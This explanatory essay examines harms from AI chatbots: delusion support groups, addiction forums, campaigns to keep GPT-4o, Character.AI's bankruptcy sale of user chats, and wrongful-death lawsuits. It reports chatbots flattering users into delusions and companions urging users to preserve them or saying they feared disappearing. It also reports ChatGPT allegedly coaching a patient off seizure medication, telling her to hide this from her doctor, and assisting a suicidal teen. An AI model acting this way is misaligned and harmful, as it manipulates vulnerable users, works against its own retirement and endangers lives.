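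James, who lives in upstate New York and gave Michigan Public only his middle name, first used ChatGPT much as he used Google. Then he began discussing philosophy with it and came to believe it was alive. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI, and told nobody how far the project had gone because he feared the company would shut it down.

James was still planning the rescue when he came across a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. A few paragraphs in, James thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." He sent the article to his friends, contacted the support group it mentioned, and is now one of the group's moderators. He says the group's calls give him disagreement and slow replies, which he never got from ChatGPT.

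A friend's doubts often fail to persuade because a friend who says the theory is wrong can seem not to have understood it. A stranger's story can succeed because it shows that the chatbot tells other people the same thing, without disputing the theory itself.

Suppose a man gives his physics theory a 1% chance of being a historic breakthrough. He thinks the chatbot would call it a breakthrough 90% of the time if it were one, and only 1% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot's praise multiplies his odds by 90, from 1:99 to 90:99, so he is now about 48% sure. Then he learns that the chatbot also calls about 60% of worthless theories breakthroughs. Without learning any more physics, he can work out that the praise should have multiplied his odds by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6), which would make him about 1.5% sure.

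This works less well for some beliefs. Someone who thinks a spirit is speaking through ChatGPT may take other people's similar messages as a sign that the spirit is reaching them too. The moderators find spiritual delusions harder to break than mathematical ones, which people can sometimes disprove. Brooks also told Dupré that people still in a spiral write to him to insist that he was onto something, and that he hears from them as often as from people getting out of one.

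James stopped believing before he joined, so the group's calls can't have ended his delusion. They didn't end Brooks's either. He stopped believing after the government agencies he tried to warn didn't answer and Google's Gemini told him his discovery was impossible. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, began to doubt after he saw Brooks on CNN, and joined later. Moderators say the group has also directly brought several people out of delusions. But in the cases journalists describe in most detail, publicity comes first and the group helps with the aftermath. For Brooks, that included shame and suicidal thoughts.

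### Where the researchers get their cases

The Human Line Project also supplies cases to researchers, journalists and lawmakers. Clinicians at King's College London analysed 185 reports submitted through its form, and it provided some of the chat logs used in the Stanford study of delusional spirals. Mehta and colleagues cite an unpublished dataset from the project. Its staff have talked to lawmakers in the United States and Canada, and they put members in touch with journalists and lawyers.

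Researchers have few other sources of data. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the gap in public knowledge on technology companies' deliberate secrecy. A volunteer's web form is a poor replacement for the companies' own data, but researchers have learned from it what kinds of harm to look for.

However, the studies are less independent than they look. Moore and colleagues say that a parallel interview study includes many of the people whose logs they read. Some of these people had also told their stories to the press, so several papers and a dozen newspaper articles may describe some of the same few people. The project's volunteers also search Reddit for stories of harm, so people whom a chatbot helped, or who had a strange experience and moved on, are unlikely to appear. New members who read the introductions and discover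 how much they have in common may also start to describe their own experience in the group's words. That may be good for them, but it makes their later accounts weaker evidence of a common pattern.

The project's figures on mental illness show how this can mislead. According to a March 2026 analysis in The Guardian, quoted by Irish Tech News, the project had gathered stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, and more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. Nobody has published how the project arrived at that percentage. In the King's College study, 67.6% of the reports didn't mention earlier mental illness, partly because the relatives' form had no question about it. If the project, too, counted people as having no history when their stories didn't mention one, its 60% figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots harm people who were previously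 well.

The project and Brooks, its best-known case, also have conflicts of interest that give them reasons to stress the chatbot's part in what happened. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his relative's illness was that this was "the next mass tort", meaning a product that large numbers of people sue over. The project referred Brooks, who is also a moderator, to the lawyers now suing OpenAI on his behalf, and hired him as its first employee in autumn 2025. He has shared his chat logs with reporters, so the public doesn't have to rely on his memory alone.

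The study had some safeguards. Morrin and colleagues report that the project received no fee for its data and that no payment depended on the findings. They coded the responses without the project's involvement and excluded 52 of the 237 because they were duplicates, lacked detail or were otherwise unusable. Industry funding can create the opposite conflict, and The Hustle reports that OpenAI and Google helped fund the Stanford study. The project has run on the savings of Brisson and a colleague, which Brisson thinks could last until about the end of 2027. Later funders may bring new conflicts of interest.

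I worry more about the members. Someone a week out of a delusion may not be well enough to decide whether to talk to a reporter or join a lawsuit. A waiting period of a few months would do the project little harm.

### Groups for people who can't stop

Other groups deal with dependence rather than false beliefs. Aspen Deguzman, a Californian who used to lie awake talking to characters on Character.AI, started the Reddit forum Character_AI_Recovery in 2023. It had more than 800 members by mid-2025, according to 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*. David, a 40-year-old web developer, set up a smaller forum, AI_Addiction. He had sometimes spent eight hours of a working day on chatbots, and he felt dismissed when he told his therapist about the problem.

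Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous is older and more structured. According to Knopf (2023), it began in 2017 and has thousands of members. It borrows its twelve steps from Alcoholics Anonymous and now welcomes people who can't stop using AI.

| | Human Line Project | Reddit recovery forums | Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | False beliefs and their effect on families | Compulsive use, often of Character.AI | Compulsive use of any technology |
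| How people join | Video call with a moderator | Anonymous posts | Open, anonymous meetings |
| Method | Group calls and chat at all hours | Day counts, advice, weekly check-ins | Daily meetings, phone calls, a personal sponsor |
| Typical goal | Recovering among other people | Quitting the app | Abstaining from the habits that do harm |

Anonymity helps people admit to embarrassing problems, but it also lets others mock them. *You Need to Drop the App* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies to 144 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers who relied too much on Character.AI. Most replies offered information or emotional support, though some were dismissive or mocking. Teenagers who wrote about heavy use or withdrawal tended to get practical advice, while those who had relapsed more often got reassurance.

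Relapse is common in these forums. One member described in WORLD's *My chatbot companion* had relapsed more than 20 times before she joined. Willpower alone seems to be an unreliable way to quit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) looked at 79 Reddit entries in which people rated what they had tried. The most common approach, simply breaking the habit, had mixed results. People were happier with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or role-playing with other humans. The sample is small and limited to people who chose to post, but quitting is plausibly easier when people have something else to do with the time they spent on the chatbot.

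Some teenagers stop relying too heavily on chatbots without a support group. In the 318 posts studied for *Romance, Relief, and Regret* (2025), teenagers often said their overreliance ended when they thought about the harm, went back to seeing people in person or got fed up with the platform's restrictions. Starting a new school term may help some of them as much as joining a recovery forum.

### Do the groups work?

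No published study seems to have measured whether any of these groups helps people recover. The 185 reports include eight recoveries, but the researchers didn't examine whether the group contributed to them. The only other evidence is testimony from members, many of them grateful, and from moderators, who have good reason to believe in what they do.

Comparing members with non-members wouldn't show whether the groups help. Suppose 100 people are in a spiral, and half of them have begun to doubt. Over six months, 80% of the doubters and 20% of the others recover. If a group admits the doubters and no one else, 80% of its members will recover, compared with 20% of the people outside, even if the group has no effect.

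The best evidence on peer support comes from research on alcohol addiction. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous' *Recovering from AI Addiction* cites a systematic review that, by the fellowship's account, found Alcoholics Anonymous nearly always better than other therapies at producing continuous abstinence. The fellowship has an interest in that conclusion, and many of the trials in the review tested professional treatment that steers people towards Alcoholics Anonymous, not the group alone. Alcohol is still a reasonable model for someone who can't stay off Character.AI, since nobody needs that app to earn a living, but it is less apt for a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day. Knopf compares internet addiction to food addiction for this reason, and the fellowship lets members decide whether to give up AI entirely or use it only for work.

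Alcohol addiction is a poor model for chatbot delusions, because a person can stop using the chatbot and still hold the belief. Brooks says some people are so severely affected that they no longer need ChatGPT and see their delusion in everything.

Research on peer support for psychosis is closer to their situation. *It Was Like a Little Family* (Sears, 2026) describes a British study of online groups for people who hear voices. The groups helped members feel less isolated and more hopeful, and get on better with their voices. Reviews of randomised trials of peer support for severe mental illness have tended to find modest gains in hope but little consistent effect on symptoms or hospital admissions. However, a person can live well with voices that never go away, whereas James had to stop believing he was rescuing a digital being.

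I suspect the Human Line Project makes people less lonely and less ashamed, and it may prevent some relapses by giving them someone other than the chatbot to write to. The evidence that it ends delusions is much weaker. The case that it helps relatives is stronger, because they mostly want company and understanding, and they are good judges of whether they got them.

The project could run a fair test without turning anyone away. It would admit every suitable applicant, as it does now, and give a random half of them something extra, such as a daily message from the same volunteer for three months. Researchers outside the project would then ask both halves about sleep, contact with other people and how firmly they still held their beliefs. If 50% normally recovered in that time and the extra contact raised this to 65%, the trial would need about 170 people in each half to have an 80% chance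 of detecting the difference. That is most of the group's current membership, so several groups would have to take part or the trial would have to run for years.

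## What do people who want their AI companions fight for?

Many people with an AI companion feel they have lost control, and they blame the company for changing or withdrawing the companion without asking them. They chose it and often understand fairly well what it is. A support group for people harmed by chatbots has little to offer someone who wants their companion back, so these people have formed their own communities.

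*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied several of these communities. The University of Toronto researchers collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members. They also interviewed 13 people and analysed 43 of the 502 survey responses they received. Most of the others were spam or implausible.

None of the 13 had set out to find a partner. Some had started with job applications and others with creative writing or role-play. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD, and six described past trauma. They said their companions made them less lonely, helped them calm down or gave them somewhere to talk without being judged. One called the relationship the most healing she had ever had with anyone.

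### Why an update hurts more than disapproval

Participants found changes to the chatbot more disruptive than pressure from friends, relatives or the public. When asked what influenced the relationship, they ranked themselves first, then the companion, then the company. The online community, human partners and wider society came lower. The company's influence was clearly weaker than the person's own, but not clearly weaker than the companion's.

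People can often manage the disapproval of others. One woman told her adult children that she used AI for business. Another, whose husband asked her to end her relationship with her companion, explained that she loved it in a different way and that it took nothing from him. Hiding or explaining the relationship doesn't prevent an update, which arrives without any discussion. After one update, participants described companions as "lobotomized" or "censored", and one person felt mocked for oversharing. However, one participant preferred GPT-5 because her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

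The ranking may exaggerate the role of companies. The researchers designed the study after seeing the backlash against GPT-5, and they recruited from communities that were still discussing it. Someone whose husband had persuaded her to give up her companion would probably have left those communities.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the tone of the Reddit forum changed after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They scored each day's posts using a dictionary of words rated from 0 to 1 for how pleasant they are and how much control they convey. Using interrupted time-series analysis, they fitted separate trend lines to the days before and after the release. A sudden effect would appear as a jump between the lines, and a gradual one as a change in slope.

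The jump was small, but both trends reversed. Pleasantness had been rising by about 0.017 per 100 days and then fell by about 0.033 per 100 days. The control score had been rising by 0.004 and then fell by 0.015.

These changes are small and may not reflect how members felt. After the release, people posted fewer pictures and creative prompts and more complaints about the model, and words like "refusal" score lower than words like "wedding" whatever the writer's mood. The sample may also have contributed, because the researchers started from the forum's most popular and newest posts. The earlier posts probably came mostly from the popular list, which may be more cheerful. The interviews are better evidence that people felt they had lost control.

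### Steering alone

People work hard to keep a companion the same. Many write standing instructions about how it should behave, or correct it in conversation. Some keep long records of shared events and prune them when the chatbot's memory fills up. One woman saved a statement her companion had written about who he was, "in case I need to remind him".

People who want their AI companions disagree about how much they should shape them. Some specify a personality in detail, while others want to discover one and feel that giving orders would be disrespectful. After an update, some try to restore the companion's old manner with reminders and new instructions, and others move it to a rival chatbot by copying its records. A woman who moved her companion from ChatGPT to Grok found that he said the same things, though perhaps in a way that was "a little less poetic".

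A person who works hard to save a companion may be acting partly on the chatbot's suggestion. Participants described companions that asked for memory documents, encouraged a move to another platform or said they were afraid of disappearing. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a chatbot with hidden goals for each conversation. They found that control passed back and forth from one message to the next. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others felt they had been watching a puppet.

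Individual steering also can't stop a company from withdrawing a model. For that, people have to act together.

### What the campaigns won

#### Replika and Soulmate

In early 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which users treated this as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. In March, after weeks of protest, Replika let people who had joined before February 2023 return to the earlier version, but kept the new policy for everyone else.

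Users of Soulmate, another companion app, had less to ask for because the whole service closed. Lai describes research that found some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, and others mourned it as they would a person.

#### GPT-4o comes back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 after 451 days as ChatGPT's default model. Many people loved GPT-4o and demanded it back under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option for paying customers. Yet this was the model whose flattering April update OpenAI had withdrawn. In Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals, most of the chats whose model could be identified were also with GPT-4o.

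Lai studied 1,482 English-language messages posted by 381 accounts in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some overlap. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate.

Posts that complained about losing a choice were more likely than others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but hardly more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the two measures overlap, since complaining that OpenAI took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. We also can't tell from the posts what would have happened if OpenAI had given people notice.

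In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the person had selected. People who had won GPT-4o back could therefore still lose it in the conversations they valued most.

#### GPT-4o goes again

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. It said that feedback from the people who wanted GPT-4o back had directly shaped those changes.

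The 0.1% figure understates how much the model mattered to those who could use it, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, the share among paying users would be about 2%. And 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 800,000 people. Still, a company can reasonably stop maintaining a product that 98% of eligible customers don't choose.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the movement from August 2025 to March 2026 through 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used a language model to sort the posts by demand. About 27,600 contained at least one specific demand, and many contained several.

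| What people demanded | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from the company | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to rerouting and other changes in behaviour | 21% |
| Control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to such relationships | 13% |
| Respect for the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
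| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or another remedy | 1% |

The percentages are uncertain, because Wu hasn't finished checking how the posts were sorted and hasn't yet tested the sorting of demands. They also count posts rather than people, and the average account posted about ten times. Even so, the table suggests that the movement was about more than longing for a chatbot. Many people also wanted OpenAI to treat them with respect, which it had not always done. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and in November a member of its technical staff wrote of the model, "I hope it dies soon".

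The August campaign delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, but the second campaign failed to stop it. Users got two weeks' notice, compared with almost none in August. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else. This made the retirement easier on organisations than on people attached to the model.

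#### The adult mode that never came

Some companion users also wanted ChatGPT to allow erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced such a mode in October 2025. The company delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

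The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the mode. The company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million minors.

A stricter age check could reduce that problem, but it wouldn't resolve the other objection, which concerns adults too. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the mode still had no launch date in September 2026. Adults who wanted it had won a public promise from OpenAI but had no way to enforce it.

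### Who keeps the chats when a company fails?

Companion users can lose control of their past conversations as well as their future ones. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it faced lawsuits from families and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It planned to wind the platform down if no buyer would keep it running, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*.

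Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026) reports that a buyer's proposed contract for Character.AI covers account details, conversations and the characters that users created. A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million in total value, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge in Delaware still has to approve the sale, after a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

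#### The states' objections

Forty-two state attorneys general have asked the court to stop Character.AI, which is bankrupt, from selling records of its users' chats, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The records cover more than 21 million US accounts. They include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and sex, linked to profiles and IP addresses, and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The company had promised in its privacy policy that it did "not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The states say the contract wouldn't require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour requests for deletion.

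Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* quotes the company's reply that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Character.AI says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that no data from users under 18 will move. More than 2.1 million of the US accounts gave an age under 18 at registration, but a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 might still be treated as an adult.

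Some of the states' early objections are now weaker. They had complained that nobody knew who was behind the buyer, which was founded one day before Character.AI selected its opening bid. After the venture fund Octave was identified as the backer, a federal bankruptcy watchdog and the court's privacy representative dropped their objections to the buyer's role as opening bidder, though Exame notes that they can still challenge other parts of the sale.

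#### Continuity for those who want it

The company's argument about continuity is worth taking seriously, because if the court removed every intimate chat, it would protect people's privacy but also erase the shared history that many users want to keep. Someone who has spoken to the same character every night for two years might rather let an unknown owner have the chats than lose them.

But that argument covers only people who still use the app. Even if all of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were American and had one account each, about nine million US accounts would belong to people who hadn't used the app in the past month. Giving a new owner what these people confided in the app doesn't provide them with continuity.

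The court could instead let the buyer run the platform but receive a person's chats only when that person logs in and agrees. After a few months, the old company's administrators would delete the rest. This would make the business less valuable, which matters to creditors, but the lost value would come from records whose owners hadn't agreed to the sale.

Courts have accepted safeguards in other bankruptcies. The buyer of the genetic-testing company 23andMe agreed to keep the company's privacy policy and add protections, according to Inc. Russia. Google agreed to exclude passengers' personal information when it bought the internal emails and messages of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines.

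Users can already ask for their data to be deleted, and the contract excludes data that Character.AI was legally required to delete before the sale closes. This helps only users who know about the sale and live where the law requires companies to delete data on request. Infobae reports that more than half of the app's downloads come from developing economies. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, wants Indian law to require notice before such a transfer so that people have time to delete their data.

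### Is it paternalistic to restrict a companion?

Campaigners often accuse companies of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good, but many of the decisions they resent have other motives. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it and better replacements existed. Keeping erotic chats from children may take something away from adults, but it doesn't override their judgment about their own good. People can fairly call such decisions careless or badly explained even when they aren't paternalistic.

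Switching models during an emotional conversation is a better example. An adult has picked one model, and the company substitutes another because it thinks the other is safer for her. She may know that her companion is software, have friends and a job, and prefer how the first model talks. If so, the company is overruling someone who knows her own life much better than it does.

#### What a wish to continue can show

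The usual reply is that a dependent person's wish to keep using a chatbot is weak evidence that it is good for her. Trials by Kirk and colleagues offer some evidence that people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead people to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment itself a safety problem.

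The first part of this reply is right. Suppose half of the people attached to a chatbot benefit from it and half are worse off, and that 95% of the first group and 90% of the second want to keep it. If we learn that someone wants to keep her chatbot, the probability that she benefits from it rises only from 50% to 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)).

But by the same numbers, her wish isn't evidence of harm either. People protest losing things that are good for them, such as a friend or a library, as well as things they depend on. A company that treats protest as a symptom makes its decision impossible to criticise, because contented users give it no reason to stop and angry users seem to prove it right.

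Better evidence would come from other parts of a person's life. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said her companion had helped her become more social with other people, which a friend could confirm or dispute. A company or relative has much better grounds for concern about someone who sleeps less, sees fewer people and has tried several times to stop than about someone who is merely devoted. How people fare after losing a companion could also help, but their initial distress is weak evidence because both grief and withdrawal symptoms fade. It would be more useful to know whether, six months later, they were sleeping better and seeing more people than before the loss, or were still doing worse.

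#### When people go elsewhere

Restrictions may also fail to end the attachment. The people Lee and colleagues studied rarely gave up a companion because of restrictions. Some moved to Grok, which they praised for having fewer safeguards, and the researchers question whether restricting companionship is the best approach. A company that makes its chatbot safer could send some of its most attached users to a less careful rival. However, the study probably missed people who quietly quit after an update, so it can't show how often restrictions work.

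Attachment alone is a poor reason to interfere with adults who understand what they are talking to. The case for intervening is stronger when a chatbot is feeding a false belief, because the person's choice to continue then rests partly on that belief. A man who keeps using a chatbot because it confirms that his neighbours are spying on him hasn't made the same kind of choice as a woman who enjoys its jokes. Even when a company has good reason to intervene, it should tell the person what it has changed.

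### Better ways to end a companion

#### Notice and gradual withdrawal

Advance notice is the simplest compromise. One person in Lai's study wrote of GPT-4o, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Software companies commonly warn other developers before they remove a feature, and people who confide in a chatbot have at least as much reason to expect a warning. Two weeks' notice is short for a relationship that, in Lee and colleagues' survey, had lasted ten months on average. But longer notice also gives users more time to dread the loss and to campaign against it. #Keep4o posts surged after the January announcement, so a company that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to remove a model suddenly.

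Gradual withdrawal might be easier, depending on what the company reduces. Making the companion slowly colder would probably be cruel. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that 22% of the discussions about models concerned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version hadn't changed, and describes the chronic uncertainty this caused. It would be better to leave the personality alone and shorten the time available each week, with the end date known from the start. Nobody seems to have tested this. OpenAI could do so the next time it retires a model, by giving a random half of the affected users a longer, gradual ending and asking both halves how they were doing some months later.

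#### Taking the companion along

Exporting data would help people who think of a companion as a set of memories and habits. It would also give companies a reason to treat users well, because users could leave instead of having to rely on protest. It would do less for people who feel the companion is the model itself. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one person in Lai's study. Someone in a delusional spiral could also carry the whole history to a new chatbot and lose the benefit of a fresh start. A company could still let people download their records, which are theirs, and offer help to those whose chats suggest they are in danger.

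Lai also proposes archives and optional access to old models. Wu notes that developers can still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. But OpenAI removed the later version, the one people knew from ChatGPT, from that interface four days after retiring it in ChatGPT. Some campaigners want OpenAI to publish the model so they can run it themselves. That would give them the most control, and no company could take the companion away again. But OpenAI couldn't correct the published model if it fed delusions, or withdraw it from a person it was harming.

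## What have families won in court and in legislatures?

Families who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown usually want companies to limit what chatbots do or to keep children away from them altogether, the opposite of what the campaigners for GPT-4o wanted. By early December 2026, these families had won a ruling that let one lawsuit go ahead, several settlements on undisclosed terms, and a California law named after a 16-year-old who died. None of the lawsuits below had produced a finding that a chatbot caused the harm.

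### What a family has to prove

Most of the lawsuits combine several claims. To win on *defective design*, a family must show that a product was unreasonably dangerous even when it worked as its maker intended. In many states the maker is then liable even if it was careful (strict liability). For *failure to warn*, the family must show that the company left out a warning that would have prevented the harm. For *negligence*, they must show that the company owed the person a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to meet it.

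Companies usually reply that a chatbot isn't a product, because product liability covers things like cars and water heaters rather than words. They also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output, and that something else, often the user's own conduct, caused the harm.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit was the first big test of these arguments. In October 2024 she sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

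The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises Garcia's allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and within a few months was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and thought social media was the problem. Besides damages, Garcia asked for content filters, limits on the use of children's data and warnings to parents, according to Tech Policy Press.

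The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether it would support a valid claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let most of the other claims go ahead.

#### Is a chatbot a product?

Conway decided that Character.AI is a product to the extent that a claim concerns the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, but not the ideas expressed in the app. Garcia had complained about both, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

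This line is hard to draw for a chatbot. Flattery comes from training, which is a design choice, but it reaches the user only as words. Conway listed the characters' human mannerisms among the design features. She didn't have to decide whether a trained habit of flattery also counts as one, but a court that followed her might treat it the same way.

Under Florida negligence law, people usually have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person. But anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test. Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google, that Google supplied essential computing power, and that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers. Google says it had no role in designing or managing Character.AI's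 technology.

A failure-to-warn claim can succeed only if a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. A parent who sues in 2028, after years of news stories and a notice on the screen, will find it harder to argue the same.

#### Is its output speech?

Character.AI's lawyers cited earlier cases over an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, which families had also blamed for suicides. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," they wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. They relied partly on users' right to receive speech.

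Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She cited a Supreme Court justice who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI makes the decision.

Lawyers disagreed about the ruling. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech group FIRE called the judge's analysis cursory and warned that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticised the ruling. On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that chatbot output lacks human intent and that treating it as speech would stop lawmakers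 from dealing with harms specific to chatbots.

The critics are right that readers have something at stake whoever the author is. A government that could freely dictate what chatbots write about war or religion would control much of what people learn. But protecting speech doesn't have to rule out all liability for it. For example, patients can sue doctors over bad advice, even though that advice is speech.

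#### What the settlement left open

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*. The terms are secret. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court ruled on whether chatbot output is protected speech.

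In the 2025 ruling, Conway ruled on allegations, left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and applied Florida law in a trial court whose decisions other judges needn't follow. Humanoid Liability, a website about such cases, overstates the ruling when it says the decision established that chatbots are products and not protected speech. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

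### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT knew he was suicidal and helped him plan instead of stopping. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, his father said that over seven months Adam mentioned suicide 250 to 270 times and ChatGPT about 1,300 times. That count doesn't show how often the chatbot encouraged him, since it would also include messages urging him to call a suicide hotline.

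OpenAI denies responsibility. It has argued in court that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In August 2025 it admitted, in general terms, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Its admission that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering is better known, but that admission doesn't directly apply to this case because Adam died two weeks before the update came out.

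Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned deaths by suicide, and three came from adults who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. One of the three was Allan Brooks, the recruiter whose story helped others out of their own delusions.

The number of lawsuits has kept growing. In October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, sued OpenAI over his death. According to their account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he asked ChatGPT about Stoicism, and over three months it led him to nihilism. They say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and it alerted nobody. Lawyers filed two other suits at the same time for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according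 to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

The Habib complaint tests Conway's distinction between harm from ideas and harm from a product's design. OpenAI's free speech defence is strongest if the harm came from ideas about life and death, because library books contain the same ideas. But the claim is about design if the harm came from a product that kept a child talking about those ideas at two in the morning and had no way to alert a parent.

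#### What counts as a cause?

If heavy chatbot use makes a certain kind of breakdown 1.5 times as likely, two of every three heavy users who have one would have had it anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's breakdown is one third. If use multiplies the risk by *R*, that chance is (*R* − 1)/*R*, so the chatbot is more likely than not to be the cause only when *R* is above 2. Nobody knows *R* for any chatbot, so families can't win in court on statistics alone.

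Families rely on chat logs, which can link a piece of advice to what a person did next. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days and advised her to hide it from her doctor. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. International Business Times UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death. Still, a plan that someone followed day by day links a chatbot to harm more directly than a change in mood does.

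International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes an unusual argument in that suit. OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a hard limit that users can't override, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that the company therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court when the article was published.

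Wan herself raised the idea of cutting her dose, and the chatbot at first recommended medical supervision. OpenAI could argue that she was responsible for what followed. California juries can divide the blame, so her share would reduce what her family could recover but would not necessarily defeat the claim. If a jury assigned her 40% of the blame, the family would receive 60% of the damages.

In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argued that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when the person at risk has been describing the danger to the chatbot for weeks.

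### A chatbot inside a school's search engine

In early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina, whom the complaint calls Emma, sued Google. Emma's school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app on its laptops, but not Google's search engine, which has an AI mode. AFP's *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026) calls it the first known case of its kind over AI on school Chromebooks.

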